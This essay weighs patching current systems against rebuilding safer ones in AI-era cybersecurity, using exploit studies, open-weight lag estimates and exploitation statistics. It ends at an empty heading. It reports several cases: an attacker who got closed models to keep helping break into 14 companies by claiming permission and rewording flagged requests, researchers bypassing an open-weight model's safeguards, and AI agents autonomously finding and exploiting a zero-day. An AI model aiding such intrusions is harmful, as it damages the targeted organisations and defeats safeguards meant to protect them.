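# Securing today's systems or building safer ones: how to set priorities and judge urgency in AI-era security

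## The choice between protecting current systems and building safer ones

Computer security budgets have to cover two kinds of work. One is protecting the systems people already depend on by finding and closing their weak points. The other is redesigning or replacing those systems so that far fewer attacks can succeed. Dividing effort between the two is an old problem that AI has made more pressing. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers will get such tools too. Hospitals, companies, charitable funds and people planning careers then have to decide how much effort to put into protecting this year's systems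 and how much into building safer ones for the next decade.

### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method or program for using it. The Firefox browser, for example, runs the programs in web pages inside a sandbox, which should keep them away from the rest of the computer. If Firefox mishandles memory, an attacker can write a page that triggers the mistake and runs code outside the sandbox.

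With luck, the first person to find the mistake is a researcher who reports it privately. Programmers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then write and test a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. They release it in a new version, which Firefox downloads in the background. The computer keeps running the faulty version until the user restarts the browser.

A published patch can increase the danger to machines that haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the mistake was. This used to take specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI speeds up this work (an N-day is a flaw that is already public but still present on machines without the patch). The team, which works at Anthropic, gave several models the changed code from 18 security patches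 to the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages. Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, produced working exploits for 8 of the 18, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla's source code is public, and the fix for that flaw was visible 18 days before the repaired browser came out. An attacker with the same model could have had a working exploit for nearly all of that time, while users had nothing to install. However, the team attacked the component outside the full browser, and a real attacker would also have to find victims, reach them and avoid detection.

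A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers begin to use before a fix exists. Anthropic's researchers use the term slightly more broadly, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. Installing updates promptly does not help against a zero-day, but it helps a great deal against a known flaw because it shortens the exposure time, which runs from when attackers learn of the flaw to when the fix is installed.

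Firefox is close to the easiest case. The encryption library wolfSSL is harder, since it sits inside billions of devices whose owners have mostly never heard of it. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a wolfSSL flaw, found with Mythos Preview, that let an attacker forge the certificates devices use to recognise websites, so a fake bank page would look genuine. Version 5.9.1 fixed the flaw, and the German news site heise online, in *Security vulnerability*, reported no known attacks at the time. But the new version protects a device only once someone installs it, and often that has to be the manufacturer. Large organisations also have many more fixes to deal with. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A hospital has to work out which of those flaws affect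 its machines, check that the fixes break nothing, and install them everywhere.

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a program that encrypted the data on infected computers and demanded a ransom, hit Britain's National Health Service. Fifty-nine days earlier, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it exploited, and the service's own technology body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. In its *Investigation*, the National Audit Office counted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts among those affected, and health officials estimated that the attack forced more than 19,000 appointments to be cancelled. The infected organisations ran Windows without the patch or versions that Microsoft no longer supported. The auditors also found that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have kept WannaCry out even without the patch.

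### Ordinary software and AI systems as targets

"Securing AI-era systems" can mean two jobs. The first is protecting ordinary software and networks from attackers who use AI. The Firefox and WannaCry examples belong here. The second is protecting AI models, the agents that act on people's behalf, and the data centres that run them. In its draft Cyber AI Profile, the US standards agency NIST labels the first job "Thwart" and the second "Secure", and adds a third area, "Defend", for using AI in defence.

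AI systems face theft and tampering. A thief who copies a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards or supervision. Anyone can already do this with an open-weight model, because its developer has made the parameters available for download. The developer can't recall a stolen copy, so protection against theft has to be in place beforehand. Because the thief may be a foreign intelligence service, specialists have defined Security Level 5 (SL5), a standard meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. An attacker can also tamper with a model by corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs, so that it works against its owner.

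The jobs overlap in practice. AI developers use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so attackers can exploit a flaw in that software to steal a model, then use the model to find more such flaws.

### The hardened state and the transition period

Much of the argument over priorities concerns how to reach a hardened state, a future in which important systems are designed so that most attacks fail. Keeping them that way must also be affordable, and not only for banks or defence ministries. Proposed routes include memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a large class of memory mistakes, and formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. AI models could also catch flaws before developers release new code. Anthropic's May update described a world in which "hacking is far less prevalent" but acknowledged many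 obstacles to reaching it.

The transition period is the years from the arrival of AI attack tools until defences catch up, if they do. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warned that it "may be tumultuous" however carefully developers release their models. They expected defenders to have the advantage eventually, and cited the precedent of fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds crashes and leaves a human specialist to write the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can write the exploit as well.

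### Three meanings of near-term and long-term

People who disagree about near-term and long-term security are often talking about different dates. They may mean when a threat arrives, when work against it has to start, or when that work begins to protect anything.

The NHS's old computers show that security work may need to start years before an attack. In 2014 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office told trusts that they needed "robust plans" to move off software such as Windows XP by April 2015. The WannaCry attack came in May 2017. Although the attack was three years away, the work had to start at once because a hospital cannot replace its computers in a week. A manager who ranked tasks by the date of the threat would have put this one near the bottom.

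The useful measure for deciding between security tasks is lead time, the time between starting a piece of work and having its protection in place. Rewriting a browser component in a memory-safe language addresses an existing threat, but protects nobody until the new component ships. A firewall change can take effect the same afternoon and keep protecting against flaws that nobody has found yet. Work on defences against the theft of AI models may have to begin before anyone can show that a theft is likely, because secure data centres take years to plan and build.

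Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by arguing that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months, so defenders had to act now. This is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't settle whether to protect current systems or build safer ones first. If attacks are months away and a rebuild takes five years, one person will conclude that the rebuild must start today, and another that it can wait until the emergency has passed.

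### Which side AI helps first

In June 2026 the US National Academies, private institutions that advise the nation on science, engineering and medicine, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*. It is a "rapid expert consultation", a short analysis by a few specialists for people who must decide soon. This one is by Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University; Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research; and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Under its terms, it contains no formal findings, conclusions, recommendations or policy advice.

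Bliss and colleagues judged that AI will probably favour attackers at first, because the two sides do different kinds of work. An attacker surveys a target, looks for a flaw, writes an exploit and perhaps deceives an employee. AI can shorten each of these steps or merge several of them. A defender watches many systems, decides which alarms are real, gets several teams to agree on a response and installs a fix without stopping the service. AI speeds up parts of that, but much of the time goes on coordination and caution. The defender must also cover every entrance, because an attacker needs only one. The Firefox experiment fits this account. The exploit took an hour, and Mozilla, which is quick by industry standards, took 18 days to release the fix. *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), which combined benchmark results, a literature review and an expert survey, reached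 a similar conclusion about the short term.

The three authors thought that the advantage could shift to defenders over a longer period. Many organisations now check their security at intervals. With AI, they could continuously search for flaws, patch them, verify code and look for intruders, using a single, up-to-date view of their own systems. The authors thought attackers would find this advantage hard to copy because outsiders lack that view. It depends on sustained investment, coordination and incentives that reward security. The authors pointed to the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to protect them, and practice improved only after serious incidents. In their view, limiting access to the strongest models may help for a while, but cannot work for long while open-weight models spread similar abilities around the world.

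The forecast has no dates. When ASU News, in *AI is a cybersecurity problem*, asked how long the gap between the two conditions would last, Bliss gave no figure and said the authors want to shorten it. They also wrote that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend. Their near-term judgement therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how each side works, and much less on counts of actual attacks.

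### Four positions

Some people would put repair first, most clearly Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *The Defender's Window*, he argued that defenders have a head start because companies gave their strongest cyber capabilities to trusted defenders first, but that it is short because open-weight models are only a few months behind. He concluded that every organisation should immediately use AI to find and fix its own flaws. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter making a similar case, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised as a warning that organisations have only months to prepare. Several signatories sell the tools the letter recommends, which is a reason to check the claim but does not make it false. The case for repair is weakest if there are so many flaws that fixing them hardly reduces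 an attacker's options.

The case for rebuilding first begins with that possibility. Xiao and colleagues wrote that a more durable fix "would attack the supply of bugs", through memory-safe languages and protections that disable whole families of exploits. They also wanted faster patching, so they support the premise but not the full position, which is that every hour spent on an old system takes time away from building its replacement. The difficulty with that position is that people keep using the old system until the new one is ready.

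A third group would do both, ordering the work by lead time. They would make quick repairs now and immediately start on whatever takes longest. England took a similar position in Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), calling it the central task to "shorten the interval between these two regimes" by reducing present risks while speeding up better defences. The full text of OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, also leans this way, asking organisations to fix their highest-risk weaknesses and to upgrade or replace systems. On a small scale, one job can do both. Brockman had an AI agent repair a personal website, and in about an hour it corrected faulty settings and removed an insecure software component, which is closer to redesign. A hospital can't combine the two so easily, and advice to do both gives it little guidance unless it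 also says how to divide effort between them.

Others doubt that the moment is special. In *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026), Mohammad Ahmad of West Virginia University accepted that the danger is real but denied that it is new. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic public-relations move and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic's answer is that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is a sound reason to withhold them, but outsiders still can't judge the claims any better. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics". In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, she predicted that attackers would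 not need new zero-days, because they could manipulate the information that autonomous AI systems act on and let those systems do the damage while working exactly as designed. Neither a patch nor a memory-safe rewrite would help much against such an attack, and it would be better to limit what AI agents have permission to do.

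## The argument that defenders have a short head start

The defender's window is the time between defenders getting an AI capability and attackers getting an equivalent one. Brockman introduced the term in August 2026. His main evidence was an incident in which AI agents, working without human direction, broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. He took it as a preview of what ordinary attackers could do within months. The same month, OpenAI and the other signatories of the open letter on cyber defence wrote of a "limited window" and asked every organisation to treat the work as an emergency that only critical business operations may outrank.

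Neither Brockman nor the signatories laid the argument out in steps. It needs four premises:

1. Attackers will get what today's best models (frontier models) can do, after a lag.
2. Defenders have that capability now.
3. Defenders can find and fix their flaws before the lag runs out.
4. The fixes will last.

If all four hold, security work done now is worth more than the same work done later.

### How far behind attackers are

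Nobody can directly observe criminals or intelligence services acquiring a capability. Researchers instead use a proxy: how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service.

Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, scored models on an index of cyber ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

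The lag looks shorter for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of around three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December but had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops. The 64-day figure matters more to a defender because it is the time between the release of the first public model at that level and the release of the first one that anyone could download.

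In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The range in its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. In a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks to test on. The networks also had no active defenders. The gap has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot's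 Kimi K3.1 Pro, open since November, performed about as well on three new networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

The estimates don't fully agree. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 had the cyber ability of a model from February 2026 but the overall ability of one from December 2025, so its lag was shorter in cyber. The lag also depends on which cyber skill a test measures. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own scores. GLM-5.3 got 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% on a test of building exploits, where Mythos 5 got 78%.

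A head start of four to seven months seems a fair planning figure for cyber, with three months as a pessimistic case. Some attackers will be quicker because they can steal a model, work for a government that has its own, or use prompts to get around a closed model's safeguards. Others will be slower because they still need someone who can turn a downloaded model into a working operation. Premise 1 therefore holds, but with a range of dates.

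### Who has the head start

Defenders have a head start only because developers restrict access to their best models or add safeguards against their use in attacks. If developers sold these models to everyone without safeguards, attackers would get them on the same day as defenders. Restricted access preserves the head start until somebody else publishes an equivalent model.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic reasoned that these partners' systems make up a very large share of all the systems attackers can reach, so a fix by one partner can protect many customers.

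OpenAI objected to this approach the same month. In its action plan for cyber defence, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company rejected both unrestricted release and confining such models to a few chosen organisations. It argued that attackers were already using the models they had, so many more defenders needed better ones quickly. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme sorts users into tiers, with stricter vetting and closer monitoring for access to more capable and permissive models. OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run these models themselves, and planned to reach them through security contractors and vendors.

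Narrow access doesn't help with a hospital's forgotten accounts or the mistakes in a program the hospital wrote for itself, because a software company can repair only its own product. Wider access means more applicants to vet and more chances for an attacker to slip through. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted the two companies' positions, but the companies have since moved closer together. In October Anthropic launched a three-tier programme of its own, open to applications from security teams, and said that the Glasswing partners would move into one of the tiers.

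Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks before publishing them for anyone to use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company used the delay to test and strengthen its safety controls. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, rather than stay with a few closed-model companies. That is a reasonable complaint about premise 2, since most defenders were never among Anthropic's fifty or so partners. Publishing the weights gave the other defenders access, but it also ended the head start for all defenders, at least at that level of capability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work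 for Anthropic, a competitor, but such safeguards are weak in any open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can remove them.

In the National Academies consultation in June, Bliss and colleagues warned that limits on access would not last, because the capabilities spread by several routes at once. They thought the same of hardware export restrictions. GLM-5.3 proved them right within about two months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Fasano and colleagues report that a model with similar abilities was freely available by September. Defenders' head start for that generation of models lasted about five months, and Anthropic's restraint could not have extended it.

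### Eight months of work and a six-month lag

Suppose an organisation has 80 equally dangerous flaws. Starting on the day it gets a frontier model, it finds and fixes ten a month and installs the fixes on every machine, so it finishes in eight months. Attackers get an equivalent model when the lag ends. From then on, each flaw that stays open for a month adds one "flaw-month" of exposure.

| Lag | Flaws still open when attackers catch up | Months until the last one closes | Exposure in flaw-months | Extra exposure from starting a month late |
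|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50 | 5 | 125 | 55 |
| 6 months | 20 | 2 | 20 | 25 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The number of open flaws falls steadily to zero, so exposure is half the number left multiplied by the months remaining. With a three-month lag that is half of 50 times 5.)

Premise 3 is true for this organisation only if the lag is 12 months, in which case it could wait four months before starting and lose nothing. At the lags researchers have measured, it can't finish in time. The conclusion still holds, because starting a month late adds 55 flaw-months when the lag is three months and 25 when it is six. An early start is worth more when the window is shorter, even though the organisation can't finish before it closes.

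In the example, each month of delay adds more flaw-months as attackers catch up, until an organisation that still hasn't started adds the full 80 every month. The image of a window is misleading here because it suggests that anyone who has missed the opportunity might as well give up.

The example leaves out several factors, some of which favour defenders and some attackers. Some flaws are much more dangerous than others. If ten of the 80 carry half the danger, an organisation that fixes those first removes half its risk in a month. But an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose each open flaw gives attackers an independent 5% chance of breaking in during a given month. The chance of a break-in that month is then 98% with 80 open flaws and 64% with 20, so closing three-quarters of the flaws removes only about a third of the risk. An attacker who gets in on the first day may also leave a hidden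 way back in that a later patch won't remove. The more common that is, the more the end of the window resembles a deadline.

How defenders use the eight months matters a good deal. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the company's own emergency effort, in which more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Besides finding flaws, they had to work out which team owned each affected system, and 37% of the findings turned out to be duplicates. Later checks showed that some patches had gone into the code without reaching every machine. Few organisations can mobilise 250 people for this, and one that adds an AI scanner without changing anything else may only lengthen its list of unfixed flaws.

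Published fixes also give attackers information. Mythos Preview turned Firefox fixes into exploits, and Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, did the same for six Firefox releases with the open-weight GLM-5.3, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can exploit a publicly fixed flaw during the days or weeks before the fix reaches users, so a six-month lag in finding new flaws gives no protection in these cases.

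### How long a fix stays useful

A repaired flaw rarely comes back, so premise 4 is true in a narrow sense. But protection still weakens as developers write new code, some of which contains new flaws, and as stronger models find old flaws that earlier tools missed. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Finding nothing wrong with a program using this year's model is therefore rather weak evidence about what next year's will find.

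The conclusion also depends on the same work not becoming much cheaper soon, an assumption that Brockman and the signatories left unstated. But the work might become much cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long run in its simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. If checking a program will cost half as much next year, an organisation can sensibly leave a minor flaw in an isolated system until then. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a serious flaw in a system connected to the internet, because attackers' costs are falling too.

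### An alarm from companies that sell the remedy

OpenAI's web page on the closing window ends by inviting readers to apply for its cyber models and install its security plugin. Several of Brockman's ten recommended steps involve OpenAI products, although he noted that OpenAI has plenty of competitors. The company is also building the capability that caused the alarm, which is another reason to look for support from other sources.

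Some organisations that don't sell AI models have taken a similar view. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", CyberScoop reported. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the think tank CSIS urged every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within the next few months. AISI's measurements are better evidence than either, because they test premise 1 directly. None of this independent evidence supports premise 3. These organisations say that others should hurry, but they don't show that an ordinary hospital or manufacturer can finish the work in time.

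The commercial interest probably distorts which remedies companies recommend more than how urgent they say the threat is. A company that sells AI scanning has little reason to point out when closing unused accounts would do more good. The open letter is better than one might fear, because its signatories asked for strong access controls, "least privilege" (giving each person and program only the permissions they need), and other protections for systems that can't be patched.

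### Harm without the best models

Many attackers aren't waiting for a capability they lack, although Premise 1 treats them as if they were. OpenAI itself wrote in the April action plan that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a case that the security firm OALABS had reconstructed from the attacker's files. One man with little apparent skill used two closed models from late 2025, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. They flagged ten violations in total across more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thought that a model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same, and called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

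For an organisation with weak passwords and old software, the head start ended some time ago. This undermines the head-start argument but strengthens the case for immediate work, and it changes which work comes first. A frontier model is most useful for finding unknown flaws in well-kept software. An organisation that an unskilled attacker could break into using last year's models should fix its known weaknesses before looking for unknown ones.

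It is also uncertain how much would change once defenders lose their head start. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached a comparable level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence of change. "Black October", a burst of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" undersells the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. His revised position, that the industry faces an expensive change in how it works, is still far from a prediction of catastrophe. It is compatible with hurrying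 to secure today's systems, but less compatible with dropping all other work to do so.

### A window that keeps reopening

Perhaps the most useful objection is that, even if all four premises are true, there is more than one head start. The window that opened with Mythos Preview in April had closed by September, but by then Anthropic had released stronger models, each with its own temporary head start. According to Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 appeared in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and by 3 December Fable 5.2 was the leading model. If new frontier models arrive every three months and open-weight models follow six months later, about two windows are open at any moment and one closes every three months.

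An organisation can't meet that with a single surge of work. The one in the example needs eight months per round, so with a six-month lag it finishes each round two months after attackers have caught up. Closing this year's 80 flaws doesn't make later rounds any shorter. If the organisation cuts each round to five months, it finishes a month ahead, for this generation of models and for later ones, as long as the lag holds. It might do that by keeping a list of its systems and their owners, or by automating the tests that show a patch is safe to install. These steps don't close any flaws right away, so a manager who is handling an emergency is likely to put them off.

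OpenAI's experience supports this. Its 250-person effort began as an emergency and turned into what the company calls a Defense Factory, a permanent process in which AI agents look for flaws, test them and prepare fixes for people to review. The agents reuse the map of systems and the ownership records from earlier rounds. People can't work at an emergency pace for years, and cyber incident responders were already strained by late October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Lambert cited.

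A decent reply in favour of the surge is that the first window may be unlike the later ones, because the first models able to find deep flaws are searching decades of old code that nobody has examined so thoroughly before. An exceptional effort now makes sense if most of those flaws come to light in the first year or two, since later rounds will then be smaller. But if each new model keeps finding as many as the last, a surge gains a few months and the organisation needs the permanent capacity anyway. A manager who doesn't know which is true can still run the surge, provided some of the people on it work on shortening the next round.

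## Checking claims of urgency against the record

A warning that attacks are about to become much worse is a forecast. People usually support it with one of four measures: what AI models can do in tests, how many flaws are found, how many of those flaws attackers exploit, or how much harm results. Harm is the measure a hospital or a bank cares about, but it has the poorest data, because victims often keep quiet and nobody adds up losses consistently. Most warnings therefore start from one of the other three measures and assume that harm will follow.

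### Why one measure can rise without the next

A model that writes exploits in a laboratory does not increase the number of attacks until somebody uses it against a real target. The number of disclosed flaws goes up when defenders search harder, which is often good news. A single flaw, such as the one WannaCry mainly relied on, can do more damage than a hundred others.

For attacks that use a disclosed flaw, a year's harm is roughly the number of flaws disclosed multiplied by the share that attackers exploit, the number of victims per exploited flaw and the loss per victim. In an invented example, attackers exploit 0.25% of 60,000 flaws, hit 200 victims with each and cost each victim $50,000, for a total of $1.5 billion. If disclosures double and the exploited share halves, the total stays the same. But if automation lets attackers reach 2,000 victims with each flaw, harm rises tenfold even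 though the usual counts, of flaws disclosed and flaws exploited, don't change. This calculation leaves out attacks that use stolen passwords or deceived employees.

The first thing to ask about an urgent claim, then, is which factor its evidence concerns and what it assumes about the rest.

### Test scores

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered the public evidence on Anthropic's strongest models. It distinguished between finding a flaw and building an exploit for a known one, two skills that headlines had conflated.

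For exploits, the reviewers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to the review, some people had seen no difference between the two because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at older tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

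Models had nearly maxed out the public tests for finding flaws, so no good one was left. The reviewers turned to counts of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Better models could explain the rise, but so could a bigger search, which finds more flaws with any decent model. Anthropic had just put up to $100 million of model credits into the search. Separating the two causes would require running old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

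The closest thing to such a test comes from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That could still matter a lot, since people have to check every report. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who had published an alarmed video about the model in April, was less sure of the whole picture and put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

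Exploit tests also leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. One of the benchmarks in the index gives the model a description of the flaw and switches off the standard protections. Only one of the fifteen or so benchmarks is explicitly about defence, so the index can rise without showing which side gains more. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks are more realistic. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

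### Disclosed flaws and exploited flaws

The best public attempt to compare the second and third measures is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which compares the flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 with those that attackers were known to have used. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the year's disclosures.

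Exploitation did rise, with the monthly rate up by about two-thirds. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11, but Mascellino (2026) noted in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that August alone had 22. Without August, the 2026 average would be nine or ten. Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a fix, which went from under three a month to nearly seven. The researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits, but they had no direct proof.

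The study's count of exploited high-risk flaws is more worrying than its headline numbers. In 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates as high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026 they exploited 75, which is four times the 2025 monthly rate.

Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI discovery let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thought this was largely because researchers tend to point their AI agents at critical software. Hacktron AI's research agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had joined in within a week. Google called confirmed cases of this kind an early indicator but did not call them a trend.

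VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited flaws, counted more widely and reached a less alarming conclusion. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, a third of them in website management systems such as WordPress and its plug-ins. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity judged that AI discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and called the impact so far "real but modest".

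The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Google tracks fewer cases and found the sharpest rise among the most dangerous ones, and many minor WordPress exploits could hide that rise in VulnCheck's total. The 1.3% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers flaws that defenders found and reported first and leaves out those that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves. Garrity added that evidence of exploitation often appears months after disclosure.

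The dates of the data matter even more. VulnCheck's data end in June and Google's in August, just before GLM-5.3 became free to download. Most attackers in both studies did not have a model that strong, so the studies can't refute a forecast about what happens once attackers have one.

Disclosure counts also depend on record-keeping, so a doubled total does not by itself show that the danger has doubled. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* explains that the 2026 total was running 46% above a forecast made in February because of AI discovery, a more than fivefold rise in advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and VulnCheck assigning official numbers to a backlog of older flaws that had none.

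Statistics on how quickly attackers exploit flaws vary widely between trackers. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. IT Brief New Zealand reported a mean of minus eight hours from another tracker, Zero Day Clock, meaning that exploitation began before disclosure on average. Zero Day Clock also classed more than 80% of exploited flaws as zero-days. Google's figures imply about 60%, and VulnCheck found that attackers had used 23% by the day of publication. These trackers must be counting different sets of flaws, and a mean responds to extreme cases that a median ignores. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers as *the* time to exploit has chosen one tracker's way of counting, perhaps without realizing it. The change within one tracker over time, such as the fall in VulnCheck's median, is more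 useful than the level.

### Attackers' agents find a flaw by themselves

Statistics lag behind events, so single cases are also worth examining closely. In May 2026 Google reported what SiliconANGLE (2026) called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but their mistakes probably hindered them.

A more successful attack followed in September. Amazon's threat analysts found a server running Cairn, a free tool that coordinates several AI agents to test a network's defences. The attacker had left the server open to the internet with no login, so the analysts could read the full history of instructions and results. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the operator supplied the addresses of university servers in East Asia and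 a goal, "obtain shell access", meaning a command line on the machine. The agents chose every step after that. Amazon had moderate confidence that the operator was linked to China.

Most of the roughly 48-hour campaign failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one database without getting in. On another server they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations. Then they reached a machine running MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical images. They noticed that it built a file's location from a name the user supplied, and confirmed by testing that they could make it write files where it shouldn't. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the agents went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. They gained full control only in a later session, as Reed (2026)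 noted in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, correcting headlines that said they had it within those 11 minutes. The attacker later used the same flaw to break into a second university.

Amazon called the flaw a zero-day with high confidence because its analysts could find no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. The case shows that attackers' agents can find and use an unknown flaw with no one directing each step. It is much weaker evidence about well-defended targets, because MONAI Label is a specialist research tool and its flaw is of a type programmers have known about for decades. But Amazon saw all this only because the attacker was careless. More careful operators may be doing better unobserved, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

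### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

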